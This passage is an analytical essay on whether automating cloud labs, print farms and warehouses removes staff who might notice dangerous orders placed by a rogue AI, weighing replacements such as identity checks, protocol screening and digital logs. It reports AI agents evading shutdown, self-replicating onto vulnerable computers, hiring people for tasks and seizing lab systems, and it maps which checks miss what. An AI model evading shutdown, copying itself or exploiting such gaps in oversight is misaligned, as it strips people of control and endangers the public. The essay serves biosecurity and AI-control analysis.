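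Labs have a strong reason to automate cheap orders, even without Kelly's figures. Emerald Cloud Lab offers operators up to $24 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes of work costs $4, about a tenth of the price of Ginkgo's $39 protein test. A half-hour call with an engineer, who earns more, might use up the whole profit, while a $250,000 contract can easily cover it. Customers with small, standard orders will therefore tend to get the least human attention, and labs may stop offering these calls before they replace the people who load the plates.

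Warehouses save much less on each order but handle far more of them. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) cites leaked documents, obtained by The New York Times, in which Amazon expected to save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. If a picker earns $20 an hour and handles 200 items in that time, picking costs 10 cents an item, so Amazon would have to automate several jobs to save 30 cents. Another motive is the risk of running out of people to hire. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, recalls that some teams at Amazon had warned of this, partly because warehouse workers left so quickly.

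### Machines that take over lab work

In many labs, one machine measures out liquids and another stores samples in a freezer, but a biologist has to carry the samples between them. Trilobio makes robotic modules that snap together and pass materials directly to each other. Ginkgo's carts and tracks do much the same job. At the time of the interview, Ginkgo had about 50 carts in its Boston lab and planned to have 100. Kelly said it had sold another 97 to the US Department of Energy.

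*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, identifies such connections as the main concrete advance in robotic labs by July 2026. The connections make labs less dependent on the people who carry plates, but probably have little effect on detection.

Ginkgo is also automating a job from which staff can learn more, writing the instructions for the machines. About 50 of its own scientists use the Boston lab. Kelly describes two occasions when scientists sent a sealed plate to the pipetting robot and the robot got stuck in the seal. Colleagues noticed and complained on Slack. Kelly decided that scientists would instead describe their experiments in ordinary language and the AI coding tools Claude Code or Codex would write the instructions. If the AI makes a mistake, Ginkgo adds a correction to a file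 so that it won't happen again.

This is good engineering, and it will save a lot of plates. But every fault Ginkgo prevents also removes an occasion for a person to look closely at an experiment. The engineer who used to translate a customer's protocol might no longer need to read it.

Humanoid robots could take over some of the jobs that tracks can't do. Kelly's interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that humanoids would suit existing labs because those labs already suit humans. Kelly disagreed, saying that people in labs mostly move samples around and that a track does this more reliably. He is probably right about a new lab full of carts, but a track can't unwrap a parcel or lift a large container of liquid, two jobs that Emerald's operators still did in 2022.

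Robots may not be ready for those jobs either. Alt and colleagues point to tests in which AI models trained on large, varied collections of robot data failed at unfamiliar handling tasks. They also note that a newer model, π0.5, did impressively well in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it, so this obstacle may not last long. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists handling that involves a lot of physical contact as an unsolved problem for robots in science, and mentions remote control by a person as a fallback.

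### Machines that take over printing and warehouse work

Kelly thinks workshops that make prototypes face the same difficulty as labs, because each job is different. Print farms are probably similar. Slant 3D's printers already eject their own parts, and 3iD is introducing cameras that recognize and sort them. A farm that makes the same toy all week can use such machines much more easily than one that prints a hundred different parts for a hundred customers. So farms that accept designs from strangers, the only ones where a rogue AI could place an order, are likely to keep their staff longer than farms that make their own products.

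Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting. Most of the robots carry shelves to workers, who still pick up and look at each item.

Robot arms are more likely to remove a step where a person handles the goods, and Amazon planned to more than double its number of arms in 2026. The Robin arm moves packed parcels from a conveyor belt onto small mobile robots. A manager at Tracy told reporters that one Robin does the work of two to seven people. The Cardinal arm stacks parcels of up to 50 pounds in carts. Both mostly replace people who saw only the outside of a box, so installing them only slightly reduces the chance that staff will notice something suspicious.

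Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, could make a bigger difference because it picks loose items and puts them on shelves. Del Rey reported that in late 2025 it worked in only a couple of warehouses, and only on the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf units. If goods were spread evenly across the shelves, people would still handle half of them even where Amazon had installed Vulcan. Amazon expects to use it more widely in 2027.

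Amazon is also considering automating the delivery stations where drivers collect parcels. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal document about the plan, a project called Tetromino. The first station would open in 2028 and handle about 2.5 times as many parcels as an existing one, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)仓储自动化再提速!* (2026). Five more would follow in 2029 and ten in 2030. Amazon disputes the document's costs and dates and says the idea is at an early stage. Parcels are already sealed when they reach a delivery station, so building all 16 would reduce Amazon's dependence on labor much more than its ability to detect a strange order.

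### Payrolls, plans and funding

Leaked Amazon documents suggested that robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* puts the figure at 600,000 by 2033, and Del Rey adds that the plans included automating about 75 percent of operations. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view.

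Amazon would otherwise have created these jobs, so it could reach the target without shrinking its workforce. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of its robotics division, told Del Rey that a highly automated warehouse with 1,000 workers today would have "not less" than 1,000 in future. He reasoned that robots let a warehouse process more orders, and more orders produce more errors for people to fix. That would protect the jobs, but workers would spend more time on errors and less on ordinary orders.

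Other staffing figures are also mixed. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that Amazon had fewer workers per site than at any time in the previous 16 years, though Del Rey notes that this is partly because it has opened many smaller sites. *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon announced plans to hire a record 300,000 or more people for the holidays, 20 percent more than the year before. Holiday hiring adds workers but lowers their average experience, so detection of rogue AI could weaken even as headcount rises.

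None of this shows what will happen by 2033. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that a senior manager at Tracy answered "Who knows?" when a reporter asked whether robots might eventually replace warehouse jobs, including the manager's own.

Funding for robotic labs is growing faster than their builders recently expected. The US National Science Foundation first proposed to spend up to $100 million on its network of cloud labs. It has since committed $380 million to the 20 teams, an average of $19 million each, or just under $5 million a year for four years. The Astera Institute, a charity, is adding about $20 million. Private investors have put in more. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic labs and Periodic Labs raised $300 million.

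The funded labs won't necessarily run without people. NSF expects researchers and students to work beside the machines at every step, and its call for proposals asked for labs that combine "technological and human capacity." The Oak Ridge roadmap describes three AI systems whose biological ideas held up in the lab, and people carried out the physical experiments for all three.

Hours of unattended operation would measure dependence on staff better than funding does, but cloud labs seem to publish little about them. They advertise that they run day and night, but they may do so with a night shift. The A-Lab in Berkeley comes closer to lights-out operation, in which a facility runs for long periods with nobody on the floor, but it still alerts a graduate student, even at night, when something jams.

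### Why some of the jobs will last

Lab work is hard to automate mainly because it varies so much. Kelly compares older lab robots to a subway, which runs by itself but only goes to certain stops, and bench work to a car, which goes anywhere but needs a driver. He wants to build the equivalent of a driverless taxi. He estimates that people still do 99 percent of lab work at the bench.

He identifies two main obstacles. One is connecting perhaps a thousand kinds of instrument from different manufacturers, many with terrible software. The other is measuring out liquids that behave differently. A person can see that a syrupy liquid is moving too slowly and adjust the pressure with a thumb, but a robot needs information about the liquid in advance. Kelly says Ginkgo has basically solved both problems. Yet in the GPT-5 project its staff had to change several stock solutions so the machines could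 dispense them accurately, and Buntz reports that the work still required experienced operators.

Companies can also buy robots and then not use them. Amini-Naieni told SynBioBeta about companies that had spent millions of dollars on integrated systems too inflexible to be useful. Moving a robot slightly meant recalibrating it, and changing the experiment could mean weeks of new programming. Amini-Naieni sells a rival system and so has a reason to emphasize these failures. AI coding tools should make the programming much faster, but they don't help when a robot has been knocked out of position and needs recalibrating.

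Some equipment may never be worth automating. The Guardian reported in 2022 that Emerald had a few instruments it couldn't automate, and the company also lets customers use manual tools. A lab that attracts customers by offering many different instruments will probably have some that only a person can operate, and those are likely to be the ones used for unusual experiments.

Robot faults also keep people employed. In an Amazon study described by InternetUA, a newer AI model raised the Robin robotic arm's success rate at grasping parcels from 92.28 to 93.73 percent. This prevented about 16,500 failures in more than a million attempts, but the arm still failed about once in every 16. It can presumably often try again, and Amazon may have improved it since. When Del Rey toured one of the company's newer warehouses for *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout* (2024), staff were fixing a robotic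 system that had broken down.

Sometimes a company abandons a machine altogether. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). According to an update four months later, Amazon no longer used the system but would use its technology in other projects.

Strateos's shift toward building labs at customers' own sites is another reason to doubt that automated labs anyone can hire will spread quickly. Strateos already had conveyor belts and robot arms to move samples, so a lack of automation probably doesn't fully explain the shift. Perhaps too few outsiders wanted to pay for access, or large companies preferred to keep their experiments in their own buildings. In either case, better robots may go mostly to labs that don't take orders from outsiders.

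### Which touchpoints will probably go first

The table ranks the main touchpoints by how soon machines or software are likely to remove them, starting with those already disappearing. The ranking is a judgment based on the evidence above, and the order of the middle rows is especially uncertain.

| Rank | Touchpoint | What replaces the person | What slows the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discussing a small, standard order | Fixed prices, web forms and APIs | Very little |
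| 2 | Carrying plates and sorting sealed parcels | Carts, tracks and arms such as Robin | The cost of refitting older buildings |
| 3 | Adapting protocols and reviewing print files | AI coding tools and automatic checks | Unusual experiments and difficult shapes |
| 4 | Picking and packing loose goods | Arms such as Vulcan | Awkward items and shelves the arm can't serve |
| 5 | Removing, cleaning and sorting printed parts | Self-ejecting printers, cleaning machines and cameras | Varied parts and small farms with little money |
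| 6 | Unpacking samples and preparing reagents | Liquid-handling machines and perhaps humanoids | Odd packaging, heavy containers and thick liquids |
| 7 | Dealing with damaged, mislabeled or failed orders | Better software and remote control | These are the orders that machines couldn't handle |
| 8 | Repairing machines, negotiating large contracts and meeting legal duties | Little so far | Physical access, trust and the law |

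The job in the third row matters most for detection. In the earlier invented example, an engineer who spent a week adapting a protocol had about a 24 percent chance of stopping a dangerous order, compared with 1.5 percent for a worker on the floor. The engineer's job ranks high for exposure to automation because it is largely reading, writing and coding, which AI has learned faster than handling unfamiliar objects. A cloud lab could therefore lose its best unwitting check while many people still work on the floor.

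Reagent preparation ranks much lower, although a lab that runs the same test thousands of times could automate it soon. Unpacking by hand should last even longer where customers send their own samples, because the parcels vary. Ginkgo's $39 test avoids this problem because the customer sends only a DNA sequence. A service can remove a touchpoint by refusing orders that are hard to automate, as well as by improving its robots.

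Warehouse jobs handling problem items should last longer than ordinary picking jobs. Stenlund reports that Amazon's Tracy warehouse still needs people when an item is damaged, mislabeled or in the wrong place. People also load its trucks because they are good at fitting boxes of different sizes together, but Amazon is looking for ways to automate loading. 金融界 reports that FedEx is expanding its use of trailer-loading robots.

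### Who remains in a lights-out facility

Even a facility with nobody on the floor needs people to repair its machines. When they come to fix a fault, they may see a leaking plate, a crushed parcel or an error message with an order number. If the machines stop on 1 order in 100, and dangerous orders stop them as often as other orders do, repairers come across 1 percent of dangerous orders. If engineers reduce the faults to 1 in 1,000 orders, that share falls to 0.1 percent.

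People may also control the robots remotely when the software gets stuck. A remote operator might see an item clearly through the robot's camera, but only for the few seconds needed to free it. The operator could be working for several warehouses or labs at once, and would have little idea what was normal in any of them.

Sales staff will probably still handle large contracts and know those customers fairly well. They may never hear of a customer who buys a standard test through an API, unless the account grows large enough for them to call.

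Compliance staff may end up seeing more about an order than anyone else. Someone who handles a cloud lab's export licenses can look up the customer, the contents and earlier orders together. Reviewing this information is part of their job, so it is order screening.

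## Whether fewer staff would make rogue AI more dangerous

Losing staff helps a rogue AI only if the staff were an obstacle, and in one well-known scenario they aren't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, described it in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone. The AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that ship back proteins. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture becomes a microscopic factory, which builds machines that the AI can use against humanity.

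People do physical work at two points in this story, but they don't slow the AI down at either. The person with the beaker only does manual work. If Yudkowsky is right about such an AI, the argument's second premise, that some workers would notice, is false in the case that matters most. Replacing that person with a robot would then make almost no difference.

But that scenario only works if the AI gets a very hard design right with hardly any experiments. GPT-5 needed six rounds of experiments and hundreds of plates just to make a well-understood protein more cheaply. An AI that learns by trial and error has to place many more orders, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice. Unwitting checks therefore matter mostly for AIs that can place useful orders but still need many of them.

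Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI to develop slowly enough for people to react easily, and points out that the program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Chemistry experiments take longer than games of Go. A computer can play millions of games in a day, but GPT-5's mixtures usually sat in an incubator for 20 hours before a machine could measure them. A much more capable AI would need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

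### How long an AI would need people

AIs run on chips that need electricity, and people make the chips and maintain the power stations. An early rogue AI that killed everybody would soon stop working, which gives it a good reason not to try. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that this protection would end once a population of AIs was self-sufficient, meaning that it could go on making copies of itself after every human had died. It would need robots that could mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years.

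The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take far longer. When he and Cotra compared forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Lee thinks robots will keep needing a person nearby for the last 1 percent of many jobs, and that AIs may lack the know-how that chip factory workers have never written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on that work because it is profitable, and that weak software limits today's robots more than clumsy hands do.

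Even if Lee is right, the argument does little to show that a cloud lab's staff are important. The protection comes from AI's dependence on millions of miners, electricians and engineers. That dependence would remain if Emerald replaced every operator with a robot, and it wouldn't prevent a disaster that left most of those people alive. Cotra also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

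Cotra and Lee discussed an arrangement in which people would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI told them. Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled people might be enough, with robots doing most of the work, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions. Lee agreed that this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he hoped nobody would put up with it.

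An operator at Emerald who follows one instruction at a time from a screen is already a little like the workers in Cotra's example, although people run the company. The AI in that example would depend completely on its workers, but they would understand too little of the plan to object to it. So AIs could need human labor for decades without that labor being much of a check on them.

A rogue AI trying to depend less on people would have to take visible steps, such as acquiring robots or having someone build them. Cotra suggests watching for such steps. A supplier's staff might be well placed to notice one, but they would have to know what to look for, and would then be screening orders knowingly.

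### From METR's analysis to working copies

In 2024, METR analyzed a less demanding kind of independence, which it called rogue replication. It treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on this analysis to argue that AIs able to copy themselves could operate beyond human control, because shutting down one server would not stop them.

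At the time this was mostly a forecast. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues then built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering obtaining resources, copying an AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running the copy and keeping it running. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still reported that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

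Three months later, models could do the whole job in a test. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working AI on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Both copied a smaller, freely available model because they have no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, spreading from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first prompt.

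The target computers had no defenses, and the models were following instructions. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious, and that criminals who use AI agents are a more immediate worry than rogue AIs. That is probably true, but it isn't a reason against checking orders, since the employee who reported Harris didn't need to know what kind of customer he was.

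None of these experiments involved physical work, but their results have implications for what a lab's staff could achieve. An AI that keeps itself running for months has time to place a long series of orders. If it has many copies, closing the account used by one leaves the others free to keep ordering. Air and colleagues point out that stopping such an agent means disabling every copy. Quietly turning away a suspicious customer would therefore achieve even less if the customer were an AI than if it were a human, and a report that reaches other labs and the authorities would be much more useful.

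### Fifty orders and a weak check

In the earlier invented example, each worker had a 1.5 percent chance of stopping a dangerous order. That hardly seems worth preserving, but a plan that needs many orders gives the staff many chances. If *n* orders each pass through *k* workers, and every worker judges every order independently, the chance that staff stop at least one order is

1 − (1 − 0.015)ⁿᵏ

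With 50 orders and three workers on each, this comes to 1 − 0.985¹⁵⁰, or about 90 percent. With one worker on each, it is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53 percent. Cutting two-thirds of the staff who handle each order would raise the chance that the whole plan goes through untouched from about 10 percent to about 47 percent.

The argument that fewer staff would make rogue AI more dangerous is strongest for long projects. Staff who almost always miss a problem in a single order can still be a serious obstacle to a project that takes many orders, and automation could remove much of that obstacle without anyone noticing a difference in ordinary work.

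However, staff may let many orders through before they stop one. In an endless series of orders, an average of about 22 would get through before staff stopped one if three workers handled each order, and about 66 if one worker did. If a plan needed only five orders, staff would have a 20 percent chance of stopping at least one with three workers per order, and a 7 percent chance with one. Stopping a single order also achieves little unless somebody investigates the customer.

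The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. All 50 orders come from the same customer with the same explanation, and many may reach the same few people. If staff share the blind spot in the earlier example, so that only one plan in ten looks wrong to anybody, they can stop at most a tenth of the plans. And if the same workers handle every order and each makes up their mind about the customer on the first, the other 49 orders don't make detection any more likely.

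The table gives the chance that staff stop at least one of the 50 orders.

| How workers judge the orders | Three workers per order | One worker per order |
|---|---|---|
| Every worker judges every order independently | 90% | 53% |
| One plan in ten looks wrong to everybody, and the rest to nobody | 10% | 10% |
| The same workers handle every order and never revisit their first judgment | 4.4% | 1.5% |

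In the middle row, cutting staff makes almost no difference, because over 50 orders even one worker has plenty of chances to catch anything a person could catch. In the bottom row, it makes an already weak check three times weaker.

A real lab is probably much closer to the lower two rows than to the top one. Repetition can also help. A technician who has prepared the same odd mixture 30 times may start to wonder about it, as the depot staff in London eventually did about a bag that nobody collected. This requires the same person to see the orders, remember them and know that they belong together. A small lab with a stable staff might meet those conditions, but an Amazon warehouse wouldn't.

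### What could replace the staff

The argument's fifth premise is that nothing equally effective replaces the people whom automation removes. If three workers together stop only 4.4 percent of dangerous orders, a replacement can match them without being very good. The main candidates are identity checks, software that reviews whole protocols, complete digital logs and people whose job is to review orders.

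Identity checks establish who the customer is before any work starts. Feldman and colleagues propose a scheme for AI protein design tools in which a university or company vouches for each of its researchers and accepts responsibility for them, and the provider decides which institutions to trust. A cloud lab could use the same arrangement. It suits the problem of rogue AI fairly well, because a rogue AI has no institution to vouch for it, however much it knows about biology.

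But an identity check happens once, so it has to work the first time. It would need to catch 90 percent of rogue customers to match three independent workers over 50 orders, but only 10 percent to match workers who share a blind spot. Feldman and colleagues combine identity checks with monitoring, because identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse and monitoring alone can't show who was responsible.

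Reviewing the whole protocol overcomes one of the main weaknesses of human staff, who each see only a fragment of the order. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype that reads protocols in several formats, including Emerald's, and maps how the steps fit together. It then looks for anything that should trigger a review, from biosafety problems to hazardous waste. Gault built it because reviewers who look at single reagents or steps can miss what the whole experiment does.

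Software can also compare an order with the customer's stated purpose. Feldman and colleagues describe a researcher who designs sequences that resemble parts of the influenza virus. A reviewer can let the work continue if the researcher has said they are developing a vaccine, but should look more closely if they have said they are studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. An operator who loads the plates would know neither the sequence nor the stated purpose.

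This kind of review can't recognize a danger that nobody knows how to predict. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes that software automatically send any protocol for making new DNA or RNA to a separate biosecurity check. It warns that AI can design working sequences with little resemblance to known pathogens, so a check that only looks for resemblance isn't enough. A technician looking at a tube of clear liquid couldn't recognize the danger either, so this weakness isn't a reason to keep the technician.

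Automation should also make orders easier to monitor, because machines can record every step, while a person at a bench writes down only some. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want each automated experiment to leave a record of the plan, the data, the software versions and any human approvals, mainly so that other scientists can reproduce the work. A reviewer could search the same records for a customer whose orders have slowly drifted from their stated purpose. The RAND paper *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes screening such logs before DNA synthesis among its priorities.

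A log can help stop a parcel only if a person or a program reads it before the parcel ships. If someone reads it a month later, it may still help the police. Logs also omit anything that no instrument measured and nobody typed in. A person who unpacks a sample may notice a smell or a nervous note from the sender, which could be missing from even a complete digital log.

Assigned reviewers can read the protocol and the log, look up and telephone the customer, and consider all the evidence together. The company can let them refuse orders and test them with planted ones, as airports test screeners with false threats, to measure how many they catch. Reviewers will still get tired, trust the software too much and miss rare cases. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes sending sensitive protocols to human committees, but says ethics committees may face many more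 proposals once AIs start writing them. If the number of proposals grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, they will have a tenth as much time for each proposal.

| Check | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Floor staff | The material itself, including leaks and odd packaging | Usually the purpose, the customer and most of the order |
| Identity checks | Who holds the account and who answers for them | What the customer orders later |
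| Review of whole protocols | Every step and ingredient in the instructions | Dangers that nobody can yet predict |
| Complete digital logs | Instructions, measurements and earlier orders | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Assigned reviewers | The customer, protocol and log together | Whatever they have no time to read |

Floor staff's one advantage over all the others is that they handle the material. This may be a good reason to train the person who unpacks samples, but it is a weak reason to keep people on to carry plates.

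Software also has a shared blind spot, because a rule that lets an order through once will let the same order through 50 times unless the software also compares orders with each other. A second check that works differently is therefore worth having. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that order screening would expose half of all dangerous plans, that unwitting checks by staff would expose a tenth, and that each fails independently of the other. Together they would expose 55 percent. A lab that relied only on its staff would go from exposing 10 percent to 50 percent if it replaced them with screening, and to zero if it removed them and installed nothing.

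Whether the fifth premise is true therefore depends on what labs decide to do. The think tank CNAS (2024) reported that most, but not all, cloud labs screened orders for malicious activity. Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues described screening at the boundary between digital design and physical work as still largely voluntary. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for DNA synthesis companies and cloud labs to be screened and monitored in ways that adapt as threats change.

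Common standards matter because a rogue AI needs only one lab that will take its order. Careful staff at Emerald are of limited use if another lab with the same equipment has neither staff nor screening. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention a proposal for cloud labs to check their customers' identities and form a security consortium like the one through which gene synthesis companies regulate themselves. Feldman and colleagues want companies to share lists of customers they have excluded, so that a customer can't just move on to another company, as Aldawsari did.

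### Labs that notice more and need nobody

A lab could automate all its physical work and still become better at detecting dangerous orders. Suppose it replaces 20 operators with robots and spends a small part of the savings on two biologists who read whole protocols and have the authority to stop an order. The biologists would see far more of each order than the operators did, so the lab would be safer against a rogue AI that is only a customer.

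A lab's loss of dependence on staff would matter more if an AI gained control of the lab's own systems, because the AI might then control the screening software too. Human operators might not notice, since they are used to following on-screen instructions. But they could stop work once somebody told them what had happened, and the lab could do very little without them. Stopping a fully robotic lab would require someone who could still reach the off switch.

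Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend that people keep a reliable way to override automated labs. They also want labs to check high-stakes actions against measurements the AI doesn't control, and to give an AI less freedom when mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. For example, a lab might keep its hazardous stock behind a door that only a person can open. Honest customers who never use that stock would lose nothing, and the lab would still depend on a person for its most dangerous work. This arrangement would be much cheaper than paying people to load every plate, and probably more effective.

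### Contract researchers and odd jobs

A rogue AI might not need an automated lab. If it can already order work from a contract research organization, robots at a cloud lab don't give it a new ability.

However, the staff of a contract research organization have to understand an experiment before they can do it, so they are much more likely to notice a problem than an operator who loads plates. Automation helps a rogue AI to the extent that it lets the AI avoid explaining the experiment to such people. At present, this mostly applies to standard tests like Ginkgo's, which are the least useful for anything unusual. The danger would grow if cloud labs could do most of what contract researchers do, at a lower price and without asking questions, and drove many of those researchers out of business.

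The AI could also hire people directly, as Yudkowsky imagined. ARC Evals concluded that GPT-4 wasn't reliable enough to survive on its own, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) emphasizes that the model could still get a person to do things for it. Sites such as RentAHuman have since made it easier to find willing people.

Hiring people for odd jobs weakens the argument more than contract research does, because a person who works alone has no compliance office or colleagues and isn't affected by robots in somebody else's lab. But most people who do odd jobs don't own a laboratory or know how to use one. Harvard's Belfer Center still counts laboratories, trained personnel and specialized equipment among the barriers to misusing biology, although it thinks physical barriers are weakening. An AI could look for a freelance biologist with access to a lab, but it would then have to explain the experiment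 to someone who understands it.

A rogue AI could already hire someone for a few dollars to buy a lamp and post it, so automating a warehouse gives it very little new. A cloud lab that runs advanced experiments for strangers without discussing them would offer something much harder to find elsewhere, and hiring people directly would be a poor substitute.

### Small orders and large plans

It is unclear how much power a rogue AI would gain even if every order got through. A print farm might sell it small plastic parts, a fulfillment service would ship goods that were mostly on sale already, and thousands of $39 protein tests would not bring it much closer to owning a chip factory. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), industry could grow without human labor only with AI at about the human level and robots dexterous enough to replace almost all skilled workers. Before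 then, AIs could design things and manage the people who build them.

Large orders would also attract more attention than small ones. Even if print farms were automated, someone who wanted to build a factory would still need land, permits, a power supply and hundreds of contractors, many of whom would want to meet the owner.

This objection mostly holds for print farms and warehouses, but it is weaker for biology. Living things copy themselves, so even a small order of the wrong one could do great harm. The Belfer Center considers AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest long-term threat. Cotra thinks very capable AIs might be able to direct laboratory research toward tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. The AIs could then become self-sufficient without first building millions of robots. This is a more cautious version of Yudkowsky's scenario.

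Other obstacles would remain even with fewer staff. Brockmann and colleagues write that anyone seeking a chemical or biological weapon would still face difficulties when using a cloud lab, including getting materials, spreading the agent and acquiring practical know-how. They were writing about human groups, and a capable AI might have more of the know-how, but it would still have to get materials and find someone or something to act outside the lab.

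An AI that still relied on people to keep its power on would also have a strong reason not to start an epidemic. It might start one anyway if it misjudged the risk, or it might seek a biological weapon only to threaten governments that tried to shut it down. Either way, it would probably need a lab, and a few days of biological work there could help it more than thousands of parcels from a warehouse. The people best placed to stop that work are those who know what the experiment is for, and a lab can keep them even if it automates everything else.
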